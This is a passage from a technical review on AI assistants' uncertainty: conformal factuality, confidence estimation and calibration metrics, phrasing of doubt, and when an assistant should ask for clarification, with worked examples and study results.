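Suppose there are 50 calibration questions and the developer accepts an error rate of 20%. Since 51 × 0.8 is 40.8, the developer rounds up and takes the 41st-lowest threshold. The new question's lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. The chosen threshold is high enough in 41 of those places, so the probability that no false claim remains is at least 41/51, or about 80.4%.

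The argument works only if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning that, statistically, it could have been any one of them. The guarantee is also an average, so a system that meets an 80% target overall could reach 95% on easy questions and far less on hard ones. "True" means whatever the people who checked the calibration set accepted as true.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts for each task. For short biographies, the share of replies without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the filter removed around half of the claims. In one journalist's biography, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept the name of his newspaper. On mathematics problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed only about 10% of the claims.

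Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), the model receives reference documents along with the question. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from another model, factuality could fall below the target, most sharply on mathematics. It also fell when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding such false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but many more replies were empty. An empty reply counts as factual under the guarantee, so a developer should also report how many replies still answer the question.

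A change of model or a new group of users can therefore undo the guarantee, and the developer would have to calibrate again. Chen and colleagues also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than much larger general models, with far less computation.

Filtering can also break an argument. If it removes the sentence about version 4.2 converting old files and keeps "That conversion probably failed", the user cannot tell which conversion the assistant means. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) address this by having a model map which claims depend on which others. The filter then keeps a conclusion only if it also keeps the steps that lead to it. On mathematics problems, they reached 90% factuality under this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of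 the claims.

The most useful sentence in a troubleshooting assistant's reply is often an uncertain diagnosis, so deleting uncertain claims is often a mistake. The developer could instead use the same threshold to decide which claims to mark as unconfirmed. The user would still see the diagnosis, and the guarantee would cover the unmarked claims under the same assumptions.

### Claims that are hard to label

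An assistant has no source to show for claims that come from the model's training. Well-established claims, such as that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, need no mark. If a claim is less certain and affects what the user does, the assistant should look it up. It should not supply a reference from memory, since post-trained models often invented citations when Naboulsi asked for them. If it finds nothing, it can say that the claim is general knowledge it has not confirmed.

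An assistant should also take care when it applies general knowledge to a particular case. It may recall that many apps replace a missing settings file, but "your app will replace it" is an inference. Al Ameen's software, which does not use a language model to find answers, has a separate label for answers based only on what is usually true and always displays them as guesses. An assistant could do the same by saying, "Most companies aren't preparing to raise money, and I found nothing about this one."

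An inference from several sources is harder to check than a quotation because no single passage contains it. Wei and colleagues found that models handled quotation best and did much worse on compression and inference. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on whether it named the right source sentences with the right labels. GPT-5 scored 18, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 and their own trained model 51. Their model still made many errors, even though it had trained on examples labelled in the same way as the test, which probably helped it.

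The assistant can make an inference easier to check by giving the premises with the conclusion: "The log shows an error in the settings file, and version 4.2 converts that file, so the conversion probably failed." The user can then see that the argument depends on the version number, which an "inferred" label alone would not show.

A label can also be wrong even when the evidence is relevant, since a model can invent a label as easily as it invents a date. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the model found a suitable source sentence but misdescribed how it supported the answer. Calling an inference a quotation is a serious mistake of this kind, because it implies that there is nothing left to check.

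Where possible, software should label text with its source instead of relying on the model to recall it. For example, the program that runs a search can attach a page's identifier to the text before passing it to the model. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a similar check for research papers. If a system links each claim to a source record as it writes, a program can test whether the numbers match the experimental log. Such a program can't determine whether a passage justifies a conclusion, so a second model or a person has to judge that. If neither has done so, the assistant should label the claim an inference.

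## Estimating confidence and putting it into words

If the assistant labels its diagnosis of the crashing application an inference, the user knows that it could be wrong but not how likely that is. An assistant that is 90% sure the file conversion failed should write a different reply from one that is 40% sure. To do this, it needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, then choose a phrase or number that accurately conveys that estimate to the user.

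### How to score confidence figures

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions, says it is 90% sure of each answer, and gets seven right. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, is 20 percentage points. When stated confidence varies, a tester groups answers with similar confidence and finds the gap in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

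The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 90%, each right answer adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the ten answers average (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. If the assistant had said 70% every time, the average would have been (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21.

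Giving every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated here, since 70% of the answers are right. But it doesn't help a user who has time to check only three of the ten decide which ones to check. It lacks discrimination, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1, and random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

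| Confidence in ten answers, seven of them right | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% for five (all right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The Brier score reflects both qualities. When everyone in a group gets the same figure, it equals

calibration term − resolution + a(1 − a)

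where a is the overall share of right answers. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and a. In the bottom row of the table, the two groups' accuracies of 100% and 40% each lie 0.3 from the overall 0.7, so resolution is 0.09 and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.12.

If an assistant discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers, abstaining when in doubt makes it withhold many right ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and the share fell below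 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Most published results for realistic factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Four estimators and what they need

A developer can estimate confidence in four main ways.

| Estimator | Access | Extra computation for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model gives to its own words | Almost none |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | One more answer per sample, often 3 to 20 |
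| A number the model states | Text only | A few words, or one short extra request |
| A probe of internal activations | The model's internal values, and checked answers for training | Almost none after training |

How a team can estimate confidence often depends on its access to the model. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 estimation methods in medical consultations, and 16 of them need values from inside the model, which limits them to open models. A team building on a closed model can usually use only the text it produces, sometimes with some token probabilities.

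#### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability, so a developer can look up the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Most developers take the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that a long answer does not score lower just because of its length.

The result measures how likely the wording is, which can differ from how likely the claim is. "August 4, 1961" and "4 August 1961" are the same date, but the probability is split between them. One remedy is P(True). As *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes it, the developer shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true". This takes a second request but avoids most of the wording problem.

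Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the prompt before each answer. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question, little better than chance, and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702, so which method looked better on average depended on the prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the better method clearly changed with the prompt.

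The average probability rose too, from 15% to 73%, and the probabilities went from mostly underconfident to overconfident in all 20 combinations. Developers should therefore obtain token probabilities using the exact prompt that produced the answer, and remeasure calibration whenever they edit the system prompt.

#### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counting how many answers agree. In a refinement called semantic entropy, the developer groups the answers by meaning and calculates −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings. Unlike token probabilities, this method treats two ways of writing the same date as one answer.

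*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three estimators on the same 842 answers by small open models. About 28% of the answers were right. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of five phrases, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted these phrases into probabilities.

| Estimator | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
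|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase the model chose | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error, but it separated right answers from wrong ones twice as well as the chosen phrases did, using about ten times as much computation. The phrases did well on calibration error partly because their probabilities clustered near 28%, much like the constant 70% above. Saying 28% every time would have given a calibration error of almost zero and a Brier score of 0.202.

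Meyer and colleagues got the opposite result from two stronger models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. On their 99 trivia questions, agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other, while the confidence number each model stated with its answer had 0.96 and 0.94. Three samples allow only four possible agreement scores, so many right and wrong answers tie. The stronger models may also be better at stating their confidence. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Averaging the two measures brought no reliable gain.

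Checking whether a model's answers agree also misses errors that the model repeats every time. In this study, those included one about a boxer and one about the history of ambulances.

#### Asking the model for a number

A developer can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, either with its answer or in a separate request afterwards. This is the cheapest method for a closed model. But the model generates the rating as text, so it need not match the model's token probabilities or the variation in its answers.

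Small models tend to state high confidence whatever the question. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 confidence figures were 90% or above. The researchers also offered the models a bet on each question: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. If p is the chance of being right, answering gains p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero when p exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

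Kim and Kang tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer itself. They put answers into the models' replies and let the models add only the probability. The models gave nearly the same probabilities to correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and tended to favour wrong answers they had produced themselves. In such cases, the probability may reflect how familiar the question looks more than whether the answer is right.

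Stronger models state more useful confidence figures, but these still change with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and the confidence for 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If an assistant searches the web whenever its confidence is below 80%, a small edit to the prompt will therefore change which questions it searches for.

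#### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that a developer trains to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. It can pick up information that the model doesn't put into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the same models' stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

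The gain over a good text-based method is smaller. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on information from repeated answers, then added token probabilities, then activations. For one seven-billion-parameter model answering questions about often obscure people and things, AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.929 and then to 0.965. For another model on general trivia, it rose only from 0.882 to 0.894 and then to 0.899. Activations helped most with confident errors, which checking for agreement between repeated answers tends to miss.

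An AUROC of 0.965 is above the level at which abstaining withholds few correct answers in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, who had described 0.95 as far beyond any reported method for such questions. The result probably wouldn't hold on other questions, because Liang and colleagues trained their classifiers with checked answers, and probes often transfer poorly to new kinds of question. A probe can also learn shortcuts. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would vary, and compared them with a classifier given only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the simple classifier did at least as well as the probe at the point where the probe first became useful. A developer who gets a good result from a probe should run the same comparison, since the probe may be recognising difficult topics rather than wrong answers.

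#### Correcting the estimate

A score from any of these methods needs correction before the assistant presents it as a probability. The developer collects the assistant's answers to questions like those users ask, checks them, and calculates how often answers with each score were right. If answers scored at 90% were right 70% of the time, the assistant should report 70% when the score is 90%.

This correction holds only for the model, prompt and kind of question in the sample. If it keeps the scores in the same order, it doesn't change how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. So it makes sense to pick the estimator that ranks answers best on the team's own questions, even if its raw figures are too high, and then correct those figures. For a team using a strong closed model, asking the model to state its confidence as a number is a reasonable start. Where errors are serious,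 asking the same question several times and comparing the answers is worth the extra computation.

### Long answers and long tasks

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which parts are doubtful. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared ways to score each claim separately. They had five models write biographies and factual texts about science and geography, and used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all the claims against Wikipedia.

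The simplest method worked about as well as any. As in conformal factuality, the software compares each claim with several new answers to the same request. A smaller model estimates the probability that each new answer implies the claim, and the average is the claim's score. If four of five new biographies give the claimed birthplace and the fifth gives none, the claim scores about 0.8.

The best AUROC in each test ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Whole sentences were harder to score, with a best AUROC of 0.72, because one sentence can contain both a right claim and a wrong one. Asking the model to state its confidence in each claim ranked the claims less well than comparing answers did. Calibration was weak throughout, with errors rarely below 0.1, so the scores are better for ranking claims than for telling users a probability.

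Five extra answers were usually enough. For a reply with 25 claims, that means 125 comparisons and six extra requests to a model, five for the answers and one to split the reply into claims. An alternative method turns each claim into a question and has the model answer it from scratch several times. With five repetitions, this takes 176 extra requests, and it did worse, partly because many of the questions have several right answers. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" "Comedian" is also correct, so the answers vary even though the claim is true.

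Meyer and colleagues tested stated confidence percentages on 100 claims in short biographies. Confidence averaged 92% for claims the evidence supported and 83% for claims it contradicted. The evidence contradicted only five claims, but one of them had a stated confidence of at least 90%. A user who checked only claims below 90% would have missed it.

Confidence is harder to estimate for long tasks, because many steps must all go right. Suppose an agent (an assistant that uses tools to carry out a task) takes ten steps and is correctly 95% sure of each. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If errors always occur together, it is 95%, and if no two ever coincide, it is 50%. Good calibration at each step is therefore not enough to determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin,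 Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors at different steps were linked in tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based only on the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the task, so testers should report calibration separately for early and late steps.

### From a probability to a phrase

The assistant has to express its estimate in words that users will read as roughly the same probability. *Analytic Standards*, the directive for US intelligence analysts, does this with a fixed scale.

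| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A scale like this makes an assistant consistent and lets a tester check whether the claims it calls "likely" turn out to be true 55% to 80% of the time. But users have not read the table and may understand the word differently. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a survey in which people gave a range of probabilities for the same phrase. Even if a user shares the official meaning, "likely" covers too wide a range for some decisions. A user who would delete the settings folder at 75% but not at 60% can't tell from the word whether to delete it.

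Yona, Aharoni and Geva define how decisive a claim sounds as the probability that someone would give it after reading only the reply. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes a similar approach, using probability ranges from research on how people understand expressions of uncertainty. For a consumer assistant, readers' interpretations are a better basis for choosing phrases than an official table. A team can show sample replies to some of its users, ask how likely each claim seems, and choose phrases that users interpret consistently and, on average, close to the assistant's estimate.

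The scale can mislead when it is applied to diagnoses, because a cause with a 40% probability is "unlikely" in the table but can still be the best explanation available. "Probably" would be wrong, and "my best guess" alone doesn't show that the guess is more likely wrong than right. The assistant could write: "The most likely single cause is a failed file conversion, but it's slightly more likely that the cause is something else." The user then knows what to check first and why they shouldn't delete anything yet.

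#### Putting the doubt in the right place

A hedge at the start of a reply makes everything after it sound doubtful. If the assistant writes "I'm not certain, but the log shows an error in settings.json and the conversion failed," the user may go back to check the log, which the assistant has read correctly. Writing "The log shows an error in settings.json. The conversion probably failed." limits the doubt to the conversion, which is the uncertain part. In longer replies, the assistant can mark a single date or line of code as uncertain and state the rest without a hedge.

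An assistant can also give the reason for its doubt. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". A user can respond to the first by explaining what they meant and to the second by looking X up, but couldn't tell from "I'm not sure" which to do. It also helps to separate doubt about an event from doubt about the evidence. The intelligence directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because a reader of "I'm fairly confident that it's likely" has to work out how the two combine. An assistant can instead write, "The conversion probably failed. I'm relying on one line of the log, so a fuller log could change this."

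### Words or numbers

Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should by default express doubt in ordinary language and avoid percentages unless the user asks for them. OpenAI may have dropped this rule in October 2026 along with other guidance on style.

There are good reasons to express confidence in words rather than numbers. Yona and colleagues (2024) argue that words can convey where the uncertainty comes from and that people generally find them more intuitive. A figure can also suggest more precision than the method behind it has. If rewording a request moves confidence by 8 points, "83%" is misleading in the same way that "127 species" was when nobody had made an exact count. Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust a precise number too much, even if the figures are well calibrated on average.

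One argument for stating confidence as a number is that "likely" is vague. A number means the same to the assistant and the user, and a tester can calculate a Brier score from it without first deciding what probability each phrase stands for. Users can also apply a threshold that suits their situation. The software from Bouchard and colleagues can delete low-scoring claims from an answer. When it removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from one model's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But the shortened text sounds more certain than the original and doesn't show that claims were removed, so the software also reports the original answer and a score for every claim.

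A confidence figure that a team has checked against several hundred outcomes on similar questions gives the user information that words can't. An uncorrected 90% from a small model that gives 90% for nearly everything is worse than "I think", because it looks like a measurement. For everyday questions, the assistant should use a few tested phrases and keep the figure in a machine-readable field for testers. It should give a rounded number if the user asks or if the decision depends on one, and say what the number is based on: "Of similar diagnoses I've made from a log, about 40% turned out right." The assistant should write that sentence only if a developer has given it such a record, since the model has no memory of how its earlier diagnoses turned out.

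### Calibration and faithful uncertainty

Calibration compares stated confidence with the world. Yona and colleagues proposed in 2024 to compare it with the model's own uncertainty instead. If a model would give a different answer when asked again, its reply should sound unsure, and if it would repeat the answer, the reply should sound sure. This is faithful uncertainty. For a reply with one or more claims, they define

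faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how likely a reader would judge the claim to be true from its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. If the model answers without hedging that someone was born in 1961, and 8 of 20 further answers give another year, decisiveness is about 1, and confidence and faithfulness are both 0.6. "I think it was 1961" would have a faithfulness score close to 1 if readers took it to mean about 60%. Hedging too much or too little lowers the score.

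One study tested GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and three other models on factual questions. It averaged the scores evenly across levels of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57 because they almost never hedged. Asking them to express doubt raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged answers they would have repeated and didn't hedge ones they were likely to change. These models are old now, and in 2026 Yona and colleagues pointed to newer work in which models that reason at length before answering expressed their confidence better.

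An assistant can be calibrated without being faithful. Take the ten questions with seven right answers, and suppose the assistant repeats its answers to five of them when asked again but varies its answers to the other five. If it says "I'm about 70% sure" about all ten, it is calibrated. But it sounds too doubtful about the stable answers and too sure about the others, and the user cannot tell them apart.

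An assistant can also be faithful without being calibrated. If it would give the same ten answers every time, it is faithful when it sounds certain of each. But if three of them are wrong, its calibration error is 30 percentage points. Yona, Geva and Matias call such wrong answers "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove.

They argue that faithfulness is the more achievable goal. A model needs access only to its own state to be faithful, but it may lack the information needed to separate truth from error. Faithfulness also preserves more correct answers. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, abstaining from all of them discards the 60% that are right, while hedging keeps them and warns the user that some may be wrong. They regard a hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider rather than a hallucination.

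That helps only if the user considers it. A person who deletes the settings folder because of a hedged but wrong diagnosis loses the settings, whatever the error is called. People who read "I'm confident" are also likely to take it as a statement about the world, not as a prediction that the assistant would give the same answer again.

When a team can check which answers were right, it should aim for calibration and discrimination on those outcomes. Faithfulness is useful when the team can't check, for instance on new kinds of question, because repeating a question at least shows when the model's answers conflict. If the assistant attributes a problem to the file conversion in one answer and to the graphics driver in the next, it should tell the user about both possible causes before the user changes anything.

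## Deciding when to ask, look up or proceed

An assistant that is 60% sure of its diagnosis can look for more evidence, ask the user, or answer now and state its assumptions. The best choice depends on who has the missing information and on what happens if the assistant is wrong.

### Context first, then tools, then the user

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the assistant should fill gaps from the context or from trusted sources such as files and the web, and ask the user only if it is still uncertain. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 revision explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to work out what a person wants.

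Suppose the user with the crashing application says only that it has crashed at every launch since yesterday's update. The assistant shouldn't ask when the crashes began, because the user has already told it. It can find the release notes itself and learn that version 4.2 converts old settings files. If it has access to the user's computer, it can also read the version number and the error log. Otherwise, only the user can supply them.

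Before asking a question, the assistant should check that the answer would change its reply. For example, if a user reports a computer problem and no likely cause depends on how much memory the computer has, asking about memory wastes time.

Looking things up first also helps the assistant ask better questions. Before reading the release notes, it could only ask for "any error messages", but afterwards it can ask whether the log mentions settings.json, which the user can check by searching for that filename.

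Before searching, the assistant should work out whether it is missing a fact about the world or is unsure what the user means. Tools can help it find facts, but it can only learn what the user means from the conversation or by asking. For example, a search won't show whether this user means that the window closes or that it freezes.

These steps can overlap. OpenAI wants the assistant to attempt an answer and say what information would improve it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much damage or the task is too unclear. Where possible, the assistant should also start preliminary work while it waits for a reply.

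### Asking what the user means, asking for evidence and questioning a premise

Sometimes a question assumes something that nobody has established. For example, a user whose app crashes at launch might ask, "Why did the update corrupt my settings file?" If the assistant only asks for the log, it leaves the user believing that the file is corrupt. It should first say that nothing so far shows this, then return to the crash the user observed.

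| What is missing | What the assistant could say | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's meaning | "Does the window close, or does it freeze?" | Answer from memory |
| Evidence | "Could you paste the last twenty lines of the error log?" | Find the log |
| Support for a premise | "Nothing so far shows that the file is corrupt. Did you see a message saying so?" | Give a reason or drop the premise |

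Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also distinguish ambiguous questions from clear questions that nobody can answer from the information given. Such a question may lack a condition, rest on a false premise or ask for something unknowable. In one example, a positive number x satisfies cos(arctan(x)) = x, and the user asks for x² + y. The question is clear and x can be calculated, but the user never defined y. Asking about x would not help, so the assistant has to identify exactly what is missing.

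### OpenAI's contrasting cases

If a user asks OpenAI's assistant for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" first is a violation.

When a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", OpenAI lets the assistant ask which of three sports teams they mean. If the assistant remembers that the user supports the San Francisco Giants, it should give that team's roster straight away. OpenAI considers it a violation to give that roster without such a memory.

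When a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the assistant should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medication. OpenAI rejects both a bare "I can't answer that", which gives the user no next step, and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen, which could lead someone to take the wrong drug.

The requested output format also affects whether the assistant should ask. If a developer wants some Python code translated into JavaScript and asks for only valid code in return, the assistant should assume a common environment rather than ask where the code will run. It should state that assumption in a code comment, which won't break a program that reads the output.

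The Rochester and Giants cases look similar, and OpenAI doesn't fully explain why they end differently. One possible reason is that Rochester, New York, is a safer guess than any single team. A developer deciding new cases needs a way to weigh such differences.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the assistant is right without asking and q the chance that it is right after the user replies. Let E be the cost of an error and c the cost of asking, both in minutes of the user's time. The expected costs are then

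answering now: (1 − p)E

asking first: c + (1 − q)E

Asking is cheaper when

c < (q − p)E

A question is worth asking when its burden on the user is less than the harm an error would cause multiplied by how much the answer would raise the chance of being right. That burden should include the annoyance of being interrupted as well as the time it takes to reply.

In the crash case, suppose the log would raise the chance of recommending the right fix from 0.6 to 0.9, and the user would need one minute to find the log.

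| Cost of a wrong fix | Answer now | Ask for the log first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, to rebuild deleted settings | 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes | 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 minutes | Ask |
| 2 minutes, to clear a cache for nothing | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 minutes | 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 minutes | Answer and state the assumption |

The assistant is equally confident in both rows, so a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 70%" would lead to the wrong choice in one of them. With these figures, asking saves time on average if an error would waste more than 1/0.3 minutes, or about three minutes and twenty seconds.

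The assistant can sometimes avoid having to ask a question by choosing a safer action. If it recommends renaming the settings folder instead of deleting it, a wrong fix might waste two minutes instead of twenty, so the assistant can answer without seeing the log first.

#### Evidence that cannot change the answer

Suppose there are only two possible causes, the settings file at 60% and the graphics driver at 40%, and the log points to the true cause 90% of the time. The assistant should then accept whichever cause the log points to, which raises its chance of being right from 60% to 90%.

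Now suppose the assistant is already 95% sure that the settings file is the cause. The log will wrongly point to the driver in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of cases and rightly point to it in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, so the settings file remains more likely even if the log points to the driver. The assistant would recommend the same fix whatever the log showed, so q equals p and asking for the log gains nothing.

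If the user finds the log with probability r, the benefit falls to r(q − p)E. When an error wastes 20 minutes, the benefit is 6r minutes, so a one-minute request still saves time on average if the user has more than a one-in-six chance of finding the log.

#### Errors that are easy to correct

If the user can correct a wrong guess as quickly as they could have answered a question, E equals c, and asking never saves time because q − p cannot exceed 1. Guessing delays only the users the assistant misunderstands, rather than every user. This supports OpenAI's verdict on Rochester.

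It also makes the verdict on the Giants debatable. A user who wanted the football team would notice a baseball roster at once. If the assistant began, "Assuming you mean the San Francisco Giants", the mistake would inconvenience the user little more than a clarifying question would. The pill bottle is different because the user may not notice the error before taking the pill.

A team can estimate p from calibrated confidence figures and q from past conversations in which users supplied the same kind of evidence, but it has to set the two costs itself. Rough figures are enough when one side of the inequality is several times the other. When the two sides are close, the choice matters little.

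### How people make the same choice

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people weigh uncertainty against cost in this way. The researchers gave 125 people short scenarios. In one, a customer asked a bartender what drinks there were, and participants could list every drink, list one kind of drink or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the length of the menu and how predictable the customer's taste was.

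With eight drinks on the menu, people asked more often when the customer's taste was hard to predict. With four, unpredictability made no clear difference to how often they asked, but they listed all four drinks more often when taste was hard to predict. Listing four drinks takes so little effort that it is a good substitute for asking.

The researchers explain these choices by expected regret, the average loss from acting now rather than with full information. In their model, naming the right kind of drink is worth 1, naming the wrong kind 0, and listing everything 1 − δ, where δ is the effort of listing. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind, a guess loses ε on average and a full list loses δ. The bartender's expected regret is the smaller of the two. With the best-fitting values, it is 0.32 for a long menu and an unpredictable customer, and 0.11 to 0.17 in the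 other three conditions. A question is most useful when guessing is risky and listing every possibility takes effort.

In the crash case, the expected regret of answering now is 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes, which is also the value of knowing the cause for certain. The log is worth only 6 minutes because it can point to the wrong cause.

In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to act or to ask after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Adding a second option, such as a second cabinet, raised the ratings for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third option did not raise them further. Making the possible mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the ratings for asking by only about 4.5 points.

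People therefore respond to both doubt and the harm a mistake would do, but in this experiment doubt had the larger effect. An assistant that copied them might ask too often when mistakes would do little harm. The participants only imagined these situations, and the researchers did not vary how burdensome it was to ask, so the experiments can't show how many questions people would tolerate from an assistant.

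### Models rarely ask without prompting

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. One example was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of several film versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked the questions directly, the models nearly always answered, and asked for clarification in at most about 5% of replies.

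Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they also seem to have led the models to treat each question as having a single answer. An assistant should therefore check what the user means before it searches, because it may overlook the ambiguity once it has found a plausible passage.

The evidence that the models "know" is weaker than the title suggests. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, which would raise their score on the ambiguous ones. The researchers also told the models to answer the questions, which discourages asking. The models were older, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

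Newer models behave much the same way. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VagueBench from requests people had sent to a commercial assistant. They made two vaguer versions of each complete request. The first obscured the goal but kept the details, so "summarize this article" became "work on this article". The second also removed details, so a request for a restaurant that suited a business dinner and a certain budget became something like "Palo Alto Japanese food".

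Researchers tested seven models on 250 requests where only the goal was vague and 250 where details were missing as well. The models asked a question first in 0.8% to 8.8% of cases with only a vague goal, and in 1.2% to 10.8% of cases that also lacked details. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, asked about 2% of the time.

Two graduate students reviewed 100 requests and judged that at least one question was warranted for 96% or more of the vague ones. They could see the complete version next to each vague request, so they knew what was missing. People who saw only the vague version might have seen less need to ask.

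The benchmark also treats asking as the right first response to every vague request, regardless of how much harm a wrong guess would do. For "Palo Alto Japanese food", a list of restaurants with an offer to narrow it by price would often serve the user better. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an assistant should ask 96% of the time. But a model that almost never asks is unlikely to be weighing the consequences of asking or guessing for each request.

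*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) similarly found that models did not ask questions in planning puzzles where a simulated user had unstated goals. The researchers gave the models the user's expected plan and asked them to name all the goals. No model asked a question, though the prompt again discouraged questions by asking for the goals outright. Even the strongest model identified every hidden goal in only 56% of puzzles in its best domain and 15% in its worst. When the researchers had models ask questions first, results improved greatly in some domains.

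### Training models to ask

Zhang and colleagues first prompted Qwen3.5-27B to ask questions when information was missing, then trained it in two ways. The table shows how often each version began with a question.

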